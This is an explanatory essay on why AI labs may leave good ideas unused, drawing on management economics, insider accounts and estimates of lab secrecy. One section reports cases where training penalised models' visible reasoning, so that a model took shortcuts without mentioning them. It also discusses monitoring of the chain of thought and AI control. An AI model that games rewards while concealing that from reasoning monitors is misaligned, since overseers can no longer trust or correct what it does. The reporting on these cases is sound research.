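American football teams compete hard, can measure their results exactly, and can watch everything their rivals do. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If the first three fail, it can use the fourth to kick the ball, either far downfield or through the posts for three points. It can also "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the other team takes over where the play ended.

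Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used records of professional football games to estimate what kicking and going for a first down on fourth down were each worth on average from different positions. The method, dynamic programming, values a position by what it is likely to lead to later, so giving the opponent the ball near the opponent's own goal line counts as less of a loss than giving it away in midfield. As quoted in *Strategies on fourth down, from a mathematical point of view*, Romer advised that a team in midfield should usually go for it if it needs five yards or less. Even ten yards from its own goal line, a team should go for it if it needs three yards or less. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked.

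*Study: Football coaches are conservative* (2006) reports that every team in Romer's sample kicked for three points in one situation where trying for a touchdown would have raised its chance of winning by about 3 percentage points.

The estimates are somewhat uncertain, because teams went for it so rarely that it is hard to know how often a typical attempt would succeed, and the teams that did try may have been unusually good or desperate. But an error this consistent and one-sided needs some explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) suggests that coaches kick too often to protect their jobs. People blame the coach for a failed attempt, but they never see the first down that the team would have made if it hadn't kicked. The fund managers in Shleifer and Vishny's account have a similar motive, since they want to keep their clients.

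The gain would also be hard for an owner to distinguish from luck. Even if a coach could raise the team's chance of winning by 3 percentage points in each game of a 16-game season, the team would gain only about half a win. And since all the teams made the same mistake, none of them lost ground to a rival that avoided it.

Coaches were slow to act on the published finding. Michael Lewis, who wrote a well-known book about baseball's resistance to statistics, pointed out on ESPN that Romer's paper had been online for more than four years, and cited professional football as another industry resisting a useful idea. Coaches eventually became much bolder, but mostly from the late 2010s, some 15 years after the paper appeared.

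### Knowing enough to judge an idea

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, give a more general reason why firms pass over outside ideas. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A firm that has never worked in a field can read the field's papers and still be unable to tell which ones matter.

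In the Indian mills, an owner who had never analysed defects didn't know how many were avoidable, so he couldn't see what he would gain from analysing them. In Sialkot, the firm's cutter had the relevant knowledge, but the owner made the decision.

This means a lab's judgement deserves more weight the closer an idea is to work the lab already does. A company that has trained hundreds of language models can probably evaluate a new optimizer very well. It may be a poor judge of a proposal that draws on neuroscience or the mathematics of voting, unless it employs people who know those subjects, but an outsider would see only that the company uses neither idea.

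Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may struggle to build ability there later, because without some knowledge of the field, it can't easily see why it should invest.

### Does competition remove the laggards?

An economist could accept all of this and still defend the non-use argument. Individual firms make mistakes, but firms that make fewer grow, and the others shrink or close. After enough time, the surviving firms' practices should be close to the best available.

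This argument has some support. Bloom and colleagues report that the Indian firms that received consulting had opened more plants within three years, as one would expect if good management helps firms grow. American manufacturers also score better than Indian ones on a standard survey of management, mainly because India has many more very badly run firms.

But the process is slow and incomplete even in rich countries. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of American plants making simple products such as cement, ice and white bread, in which a plant near the top of the range was about twice as productive as one near the bottom. Atkin and colleagues cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found in 1961 that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt a better kind of coke oven. They all adopted it eventually, so selection, or the threat of it, may well have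 worked. But during that decade, an observer who concluded that the oven was no better because firms weren't using it would have been wrong.

A 50 per cent tariff on foreign cloth protected badly run mills in India. They were also protected from better-run rivals, because a firm could grow only as far as the owner's family could supervise it. Owners trusted only relatives with important decisions, partly because the courts were little help against a manager who stole. The number of brothers and sons of the leading director predicted a firm's size much better than the quality of its management did. Firms in Sialkot had no such protection, since they exported nearly everything into competitive markets, but the better die still went unused there.

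The other part of the defence is that firms that seem to be making mistakes may be avoiding expenses or other burdens that the researcher missed. The best evidence for this is a follow-up study of the Indian plants, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020). It found that nine years after the experiment began, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors lacked the time to keep the practices going. An owner who had turned down the consultants because of the demands on directors' time was therefore worried about a real burden, and $3,000 was too low an estimate of what the changes required.

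This only partly justifies the original decisions. David McKenzie, one of the researchers, reports for the World Bank that the treated plants were still about 20 percentage points ahead of the comparison plants in their use of the practices. The owners had kept many of them for years after the free help ended. Over nearly a decade, many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another, despite local competition.

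### How far AI labs resemble these firms

The most obvious difference between AI labs and the Indian mills is what their staff know. Some mill owners had never heard of standard practices in their own field, which is hard to imagine at an AI lab. This ignorance explains much of the Indian result, so that study should count for less than the other two.

Labs also get faster feedback. A coach may need many seasons to notice the value of going for it on fourth down, while a team at a lab can compare two small models within days. When such a test can settle whether an idea works, a lab's manager can check the result directly, much as the Sialkot owner learned the truth by watching the cutter work for a couple of minutes. But some ideas need months of work by specialists before anyone can tell whether they help, so the manager has to rely on the specialists, who may have their own projects to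 protect. No study like the one in Sialkot has measured how often this happens in AI labs.

Fast growth makes it harder to tell whether AI labs leave more or fewer gains unused than these firms do. A football maker with an 8 per cent margin has good reason to save 1 per cent of its costs, yet most football makers pass up the saving. A lab whose sales are multiplying can ignore far larger savings for a while, and its best people are probably as short of time as the mill owners were. A big lead in money or computing power can also keep a lab at the front even if it neglects many ideas, much as a large family did for an Indian mill. But as a lab's computing bill grows, so does the value of saving 1 per cent of it, and an idea that wasn't worth a month of an engineer's time two years ago may be worth it now.

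## Accounts and records from inside AI labs

For AI labs, the closest substitutes for the studies of mills and football makers are accounts by current and former employees, labs' disclosures about their training runs, and reports by outside evaluators who have seen internal data. These sources can show where good ideas tend to stall, but not how often.

### Who picks up an idea

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how one lab works. He joined OpenAI in May 2024, after co-founding the software company Segment, and left about 13 months later. In that time the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000. When he arrived, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and colleagues told him there wasn't one, although he says there was by the time he wrote the account. Ideas came from individuals, especially in research. The leader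 of the coding product Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" who chooses a problem and sees how it turns out.

An idea that people like can be developed very quickly at OpenAI. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that showed promise. Three or four prototypes of Codex, an AI agent that writes software, were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. A team of about 17 then built the product in seven weeks. When they needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day.

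According to French-Owen, OpenAI already had a few internal coding tools that worked very well by February 2025. Outsiders could see very little of this. Anyone who took the lack of a public OpenAI coding agent that month as a sign that the lab doubted the idea would have been wrong.

The same freedom can leave other ideas with nobody to work on them. French-Owen says most research happened because a problem caught a researcher's interest, and that problems considered boring or already solved would probably be left alone. Many of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from rather boring changes.

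Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who choose their projects independently. If each has a 0.3 per cent chance of taking up an exciting idea, an average of three will work on it, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that nobody will. If each is a tenth as likely to take up an equally good but duller idea, there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody will work on it. A lab could easily have four teams building the same thing and none looking at something just as valuable. French-Owen saw plenty of duplication at OpenAI, including about half a dozen software libraries for jobs like managing queues, but that doesn't mean the company had covered everything else.

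An idea that does well in a small experiment also needs someone to take it to a larger scale. French-Owen writes that the best research managers combined many separate efforts in a bigger training run, and that there were very few such managers.

Outsiders' ideas sometimes reach AI labs. OpenAI paid a lot of attention to Twitter, and if a post about the company went viral, someone there would probably read it and consider it. This makes a lab more likely to have heard of an idea that fits in a post and appeals to many people, but it has much less effect for an idea that takes forty pages to explain.

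French-Owen calls his account a little window into a big place. He worked on products, liked the company, thought he might go back, and left out trade secrets. His claim that the best ideas tended to win is the hardest of his claims to check, because someone inside a lab sees the ideas that won, and perhaps a few that lost in public, but has no list of the ones nobody tried.

### Changing what other people rely on

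Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies ways to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he considers an AI company that doesn't take seriously the risk of its models pursuing goals nobody intended, but has ten employees who do. He imagines they are fairly free to act as they choose and have perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Their measures would have to use few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or the company would reverse them. He thinks ten very thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

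Some of the people who replied were much less hopeful. One, whom others in the discussion call Rohin, drew on experience at Google and thought that almost no useful measures would leave everyone else's work untouched, since even finding out how a system works means bothering the people who know. Another commenter agreed, and said that once a system works, even barely, its builders usually move on. Anyone who wants to change it then has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

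That risk can cancel out a real gain. Suppose a new way of ordering the training data would save 1 per cent of the cost of a big run, but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a fault that wastes half the run. The expected loss is also 1 per cent, so a sensible manager has no reason to adopt it.

Rohin made one exception, for reviewing AI systems' actions inside the company after the fact. This would inconvenience some people slightly. Another participant replied that Rohin was relying too heavily on Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

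French-Owen's experience gives both of them some support. A few people could start Codex without anyone's permission because it was new. But much of OpenAI's existing code was written on the assumption that everything was a chat message or a conversation, and he warns that it was risky for engineers to ignore this. An idea for a separate tool probably has a better chance of adoption than an equally good change to a training recipe that hundreds of people share. If a lab doesn't use an idea, that should therefore count more against a separate tool than against a change to a shared recipe.

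One employee of a lab may know all about a method while the engineer who could use it has never come across it. In the discussion, Rohin described poor information flow as the default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if the company works hard to prevent it. Rohin admitted that this view might reflect Google too much, but was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree than disagree. At OpenAI, French-Owen couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and he regularly read news about the company in the press before hearing it at work.

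Rohin also thought 3 per cent of the company's computing power was far too much for the ten. They would be about 1 per cent of the researchers, and Rohin reduced their share further, to 0.3 per cent, partly because their work was presumably less useful to the company than the other researchers' work. Otherwise, the others would already be doing what the ten were doing.

This is the non-use argument, applied by someone with experience of a large company to their colleagues. It is quite reasonable as a guess about what the company values, and Rohin thought 0.3 per cent was enough for useful safety work. But if managers allocate computing power on this basis, the ideas that have been tested least will also get the least further testing, and outsiders will learn little from seeing that no lab uses them.

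A commenter who had left OpenAI said that many of the policies safety advocates had pushed for, including some the commenter had pushed for, were useful mainly as signals of commitment. The commenter gave this as a reason not to blame labs for everything they don't do.

All of this is informed opinion about an imaginary company. Nobody in the discussion listed measures that a real lab had turned down. The disagreement over Google also shows how much insiders' views can depend on which lab they know.

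### Labs that broke their own rules

Labs' disclosures of their own mistakes are better evidence in one respect, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Several recent ones concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this text to check whether the model is cheating. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. For this reason, Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in the chain of thought.

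*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google believed in this method and had adopted it, yet one of its own runs did the opposite. If asked, Google would have said in good faith that it followed the rule. The numbers also show how easily a lab could misread a test, because a researcher who looked only at the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty worked very well.

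Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's own reports of similar mistakes. In about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the system that scored the model could see its reasoning. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

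Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the larger error, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught such errors fairly reliably before training. A check of 100 random episodes would almost certainly have included at least one of the 8 per cent that were affected, but would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of catching an error that affected one episode in 10,000.

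Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it didn't make this check. In what it calls a wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all kept the reasoning hidden. That would be the disadvantage of the culture French-Owen describes at OpenAI, where several groups could each do good work while a dull job that belonged to none of them went undone.

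Redwood Research doesn't treat these slips as typical of how carefully Anthropic carries out its safety work, because Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on being able to read the model's reasoning. Redwood Research also says OpenAI seems to have avoided the problem, and has heard that some people there put a lot of effort into doing so. If that is right, a lab can avoid the problem when someone takes responsibility for it. But the comparison depends on companies finding and reporting their own errors, and a lab that has reported no slips may not have looked for them.

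Labs can also misjudge which of their methods produce a given behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, investigated which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. To their surprise, most of it seemed to come from the initial training on text combined with training on example responses, and little from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores. The result was informal and covered only one family of models, and the later stages have other purposes. Still, it weakens the assumption that a method must be useful because a lab uses it, since the lab may not have measured that method's effect separately.

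### The queue for experiments

French-Owen says that nearly every other expense at OpenAI was negligible compared with the cost of graphics processors. The processors for one niche feature of Codex cost as much as the entire infrastructure of Segment, which handled a good part of the internet's traffic. Because testing on a large model is so expensive, such a company can think of far more ideas than it has the chips to test, or the people who can tell what the results mean.

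A queue of untested ideas weakens the non-use argument, since an idea may be unused only because the lab hasn't tested it yet. Suppose a team thinks of 100 ideas a month and can properly test 40. If it chooses among them at random, the testing link *t* is 0.4. Lowering the middling idea's *t* from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the Bayes factor against it from non-use from 1.8 to 1.3.

If AI lets the team test 80 ideas a month, *t* returns to 0.8 and the factor to 1.8. But if AI also suggests ideas and the monthly list grows to 300, the team tests only 27 per cent of the list, even though that is twice as many ideas as it used to test, and the factor falls to about 1.2. A team that is good at choosing will do better than in this invented example, because it will test most of its good ideas early, while a team that chooses whatever is most exciting may do worse.

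### Whether AI shortens the queue

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

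*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

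Other labs may not have sped up as much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Google was assessing itself, and the two companies may also be measuring different things.

Even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, it may not be working through its ideas twice as fast. A lab could improve its models faster by testing more of the ideas it already has, or by having better ideas while leaving more ideas untested. METR's headline figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

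A survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, suggests that the list of untested ideas can easily get longer. The more than 600 scientists surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the delays move to later stages, especially physical experiments and checking results. Scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which would leave unusual ideas waiting even longer.

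Part of the reason may be that scientists use AI to find things to test. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate.

But Codreanu and colleagues surveyed scientists in general, many of whom have to grow cells or mix chemicals, which an AI model can't do from a chat window. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the same study found AI was not helping as much in the laboratory. Most experiments at an AI lab are computer programs, so an AI agent can write one, start it and read the result without help. AI labs should therefore be able to shorten their queues more easily than a biology department can. They still have a limited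 number of chips, which limits how many experiments they can run, however quickly an agent designs them.

AI-run research probably strengthens the non-use argument for ideas that are easy to test and score, where automated search helps most. A lab that wasn't using such an idea in 2024 may never have found time to test it, but by late 2026 it could have had an agent try it overnight. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, however, so it can't show whether labs are any quicker to test ideas that need a very large run or months of expert judgement.

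Labs' claims about their own speed need similar care. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions, and the difficulty people have in giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Employees who are wrong about how much AI helps them could be just as wrong about how thoroughly their lab has searched for ideas.

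A company's public statements can also sound more certain than its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but an outsider who read only that statement would have been too sure of it. An outsider who hears that a lab has "looked into" an idea usually has even less information.

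## Estimates of what labs know that outsiders do not

When an outsider finds no sign that any lab uses an idea, a lab may still be using it in secret, or may have tested it, seen it fail and told nobody. If a lab is using it in secret, the idea is probably good and it is a mistake to dismiss it for apparent non-use, although that lab doesn't need an outsider to suggest it. If the idea failed a lab's test, dismissing it is probably right, though somebody at the lab has much better grounds for doing so than a person who argues from non-use.

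The Bayes factor against the middling idea falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if outsiders learn of only half the cases in which labs adopt it, instead of 90 per cent. Nobody outside a lab can count its secrets, but several people have tried to estimate their value.

### Secret methods and computing power

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for signs of secret methods in the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If a company has better methods than its rivals, its models should outscore theirs when trained at about the same time with the same amount of computation.

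The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and corrected them for guessing. They then fitted a regression, a formula that divides each score into contributions from different causes:

score = constant + compute + period + company + model

The formula puts scores on a logarithmic scale, because a gain of five percentage points is harder near the top of an exam than in the middle. The compute term reflects how much computation went into training. Ten times as much computation would typically raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term captures improvements that developers in general had made by a given date, and the company term captures one developer's lasting advantage over others. The model term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

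Each term in the regression is equivalent to multiplying computation by some factor. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much computation. The company effects, measured against small developers, ranged from a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The regression's coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out no advantage.

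Mertens and colleagues list good data and "teacher" models among the possible causes of a high factor, so one doesn't necessarily come from a secret training method. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one will look very efficient, because the regression doesn't count the computation that went into the large one.

Company effects mattered much less for the best models. The researchers attributed to computation 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88 per cent of that of GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. Training computation rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, more than enough to explain the improvement by itself. OpenAI's estimated company advantage over Meta, which made Llama, had only about the same effect as doubling the computation.

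Labs could have valuable secrets even if those secrets explain little of the improvement in their models, because almost any method has a small effect compared with a 5,000-fold increase in computation. For example, a secret method that halved the computation needed for a given score would be extremely valuable to a lab, but it would account for less than a tenth of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

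OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4.5 took, so the researchers used an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of computation falls by about a quarter but is still the largest. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the models that depended on such estimates and found the same general pattern.

A more serious limitation is that the study's main analysis excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, and so leaves out what was probably the most valuable secret method of the period. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the researchers excluded them because the data didn't include the computation used to write it. When the researchers put them back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale still mattered most.

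### Differences within one company

Models from the same company also differed greatly in efficiency. After accounting for computation, release period and company, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its computation 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. On their scale, that is the difference between scoring 50 and 78 per cent with the same amount of training computation.

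If much of this spread is waste, labs often fail to use the best methods they already have. A team might repeat a mistake that colleagues had already solved, or a training run might turn out badly. The researchers think the spread could mean that model design can still improve a lot. The fact that labs don't use an idea would then be weaker evidence against it, since a lab that neglects its own good methods could easily neglect an outsider's.

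But a company may also train models for different purposes. A model built to write software could score poorly on a general exam even if the company wasted nothing in training it. The spread grew from 41-fold to 186-fold when the researchers used a mathematics test instead, which is some evidence for this explanation. They suggest that some developers had aimed for mathematical ability.

Some of the spread may come from release timing and estimation error rather than waste or specialisation. Each release period lasted most of a year, so a model from the end of one could benefit from methods that didn't exist at its beginning. Errors in the estimates of computation also end up in the model term. A better test for waste would score each company's models on many different tasks, because a model that used its computation poorly on all of them would be much stronger evidence of waste than one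 that did badly on a single exam.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models provide another way to estimate what labs know, because outsiders can examine them and many come with technical reports. If they perform nearly as well as closed models, the closed labs' secrets may not improve performance much.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Under a stricter definition of catching up, which required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

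*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for the gap between open and closed models, from 3 December. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different index from Epoch AI, so the fall from four months to three doesn't show that open models are catching up.

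The estimated gap can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3, an open model from July, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index weighted towards coding and AI agents. On Epoch AI's index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

Developers may also prepare their models for well-known public tests. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests, and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. In some subjects the gap is larger than the overall average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, both from autumn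 2026.

### Why the gap doesn't measure secret methods

An open developer can match a closed model's answers without knowing how the lab produced the model. It can do this through distillation, which loosely means training one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. It suggests that distillation could reduce the computation a developer needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. An open model that is four months behind in performance could therefore be much further behind in methods.

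However, developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation to make a model reason well on many kinds of task. Companies that have built good open reasoning models have probably had to learn how to do that training themselves.

Differences in computing power can make secret methods look more important than they are. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if those two had known every method Anthropic knew, they might still have fallen behind. Open developers stay fairly close on much smaller budgets, which suggests that they have good methods of their own or that distillation helps them a great deal.

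The published gap is also counted from the day a closed model is released, though the lab may have had the model for some time. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, with gold-medal performance at a leading mathematics competition, that the public would not get for months.

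*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that labs will have more reason to hold models back as AI gets better at research, because selling a model that is good at research would help rivals with theirs. But competition also gives labs a reason to release models sooner, so the gap between their internal and public models could grow or shrink.

### Two and a half months of foresight

In his post with Anders, Buck Shlegeris tried to estimate the value of inside information more directly. He compared the private information he would get as an employee of a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that showed him what he would know in the future. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the lab employees he asked was similar.

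This estimate depends on Shlegeris's contacts and goals. He regularly talks to researchers at the labs and hears rumours about their work, so an outsider without those contacts would gain more from a job there. He also counted only information that would help him make AI go well. A rival trying to build a cheaper model might value the same lab's secrets much more.

Buck and Anders rank three areas by how useful the hidden information in each is. They put safety practice first, because lab employees know much more than outsiders about how labs train models to behave well, which problems come up, and how labs deal with them. Their main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how the leading labs do it. But one commenter thought character training was already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both written about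 it.

Advance knowledge of what models can do comes second. It is worth less than it used to be because labs now usually release models soon after finishing and testing them. Algorithms and network designs come last. Shlegeris thinks no publicly known change in network design since the first GPT model has been important for understanding how to align AI. That makes secret algorithms less useful for his purposes, but labs may still have many of them.

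Shlegeris separately argues that labs have few important algorithmic secrets, partly because open models aren't far behind, so his view doesn't independently confirm what the open-model gap suggests. He also acknowledges that distillation makes open developers' methods look better than they are.

A commenter on Buck and Anders had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and couldn't reconcile this with such a small gap. The commenter suggested that distillation might help more than Buck and Anders implied, that open models might be less good than they seem, or that the secrets might not matter much. No published work has settled which of these is right.

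### OpenAI's mistake about its rivals

OpenAI used reinforcement learning on chains of thought to produce o1, the first reasoning model. It had an early form of this work, known as Q*, by November 2023, but didn't release o1 until September 2024. Buck and Anders say they heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method.

If this is true, people at one of the world's best-informed companies made the same error outsiders make with the non-use argument. They had an idea that worked very well, and they assumed other strong labs must have found it too. The report is second-hand, and Buck and Anders don't say who at OpenAI believed this or why, but later events fit it. According to Epoch AI, several labs built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training computation. They evidently had the skill to do it, so before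 the release they may have lacked the knowledge that it would work.

OpenAI kept the details private, so its mistake may have done it little harm. A researcher who made the same assumption and published the method in early 2024 could have given every rival a large head start.

The episode also shows how much the open-model gap can understate what labs know that outsiders don't. By Raschka's measure, the open model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days (a little over four months) behind when it came out in January 2025. By then, OpenAI had been working on the method for at least 14 months, counting from November 2023. The early version was surely worse than o1, so this isn't a 14-month lead in performance. But for most of that time, an outsider who proposed training models this way would have seen no product that used the method.

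### Failures that nobody publishes

Labs probably have many more secret failures than secret successes. Most of their computing budget goes on experiments rather than on training the final models, according to Epoch AI, and most experiments don't lead to an improvement. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements to nanochat in about 700 experiments. A lab with a similar success rate would have about 34 failures for every success. Labs choose their experiments differently, so the real ratio could be much higher or lower.

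Buck and Anders give one example of a valuable negative result. They think OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough to produce massive gains. Knowing this would have helped outsiders who were planning research around the possibility of such gains.

The middling idea illustrates how useful such a record is. An outsider who sees no lab using the idea should give it a 12 per cent chance of being good. Suppose an employee can look up whether any lab has tested it. If one has, and nobody visibly uses the idea, the chance is about 8 per cent. If none has, the chance is the original 20 per cent. The outsider's 12 per cent is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each case is.

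Whether a lab has already tested an idea could decide whether it is worth an experiment. An outsider who can't see the lab's records may repeat a test that has already failed, or abandon an idea that nobody has tried. Even an employee who can see them would need to know how good the test was, and after a few years the records may not include enough detail to check.

Some ideas also have no clear result yet. A commenter on Buck and Anders wrote that people inside a lab may think about and work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas never work, and labs neglect other important ideas. So even if no lab uses an idea, a lab may have a team that still expects it to succeed.

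### What people inside labs don't know

Secrecy between teams, which French-Owen encountered at OpenAI, keeps some of a lab's knowledge from its own staff. Buck and Anders estimate that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. That still leaves a good deal hidden from employees, so one who has never heard of a project at their own lab can't safely conclude that it doesn't exist.

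Employees know even less about rival labs. Some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely, and Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another. But DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. A well-connected outsider may know as much about rival labs as an employee who mostly talks to colleagues.

How freely secrets move between labs affects whether publishing an idea would help anyone. Buck and Anders believe that little important information is common knowledge among the leading companies but unknown to the public. The commenter who thought labs had many trade secrets believed that far more information passed between labs than from labs to open developers. If that commenter is right, the leading labs may learn little from a paper that helps everyone else.

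Another commenter on Buck and Anders suggested that employees who believe their lab has the secret to some ability may disregard outside research on it. The commenter was generalizing about established companies and start-ups, and gave no example from an AI lab.

Outsiders also have unpublished results, and developers with less computing power have reasons to pursue different ideas. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips pushes such companies towards risky ideas that might save a lot of computation. A lab planning a much larger training run has more to lose if such an idea fails, and may keep to methods it trusts. DeepSeek developed several influential methods while short of chips. Epoch AI's author still expects the richest labs to find more new methods overall, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers.

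### What an outsider can check

An outsider can start by checking open models to see whether anyone has adopted an idea, but these models reveal much more about some kinds of ideas than others.

| Kind of idea | What open models can reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | The design itself, since it comes with the download | Designs that only closed labs use |
| Optimizer and stages of training | Whatever the developer's technical report describes | Closed labs' choices |
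| Training data and its order | Usually only a general description | The detailed recipe, even for open models |
| Character training and other safety practice | How the finished model behaves, and any published method | Most of what closed labs do in practice |
| Methods that help only at the largest scale | Little, if open developers can't afford the run | Results from the biggest training runs |
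| Failed experiments | An occasional mention in a report | Nearly all of them |

The schoolteacher's proposal is one of the hardest to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full data recipe. Downloading the models does not reveal the order in which their training text was used.

Outsiders can easily check whether open models use a particular network design, but the result is not conclusive. If a leading open model uses the design, at least one competent developer thought it worth adopting. If no open model uses it, closed labs might still do so, or open developers might lack the computing power to make it worthwhile.

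An outsider can also use open models to test an idea that nobody seems to have adopted. If the idea is a way to improve a finished model, they can try the method on a downloaded one. The best open models now score about as well as closed models did three months ago. These can be expensive to work with (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), but smaller ones are available. A clear improvement would show that the method adds something to what the model's developer had done, though a closed lab might already have been using it for a year.

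## How safety methods have been taken up or left unused

The invented "costly safety idea" had only a 2.5 per cent chance of being visibly in use even if it was good, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from its absence. But Anthropic was using two real safety ideas within about two months of their publication, compared with eleven months between the Chinchilla paper and Meta's LLaMA models. Other safety measures that look nearly as cheap are in use at some labs but not others.

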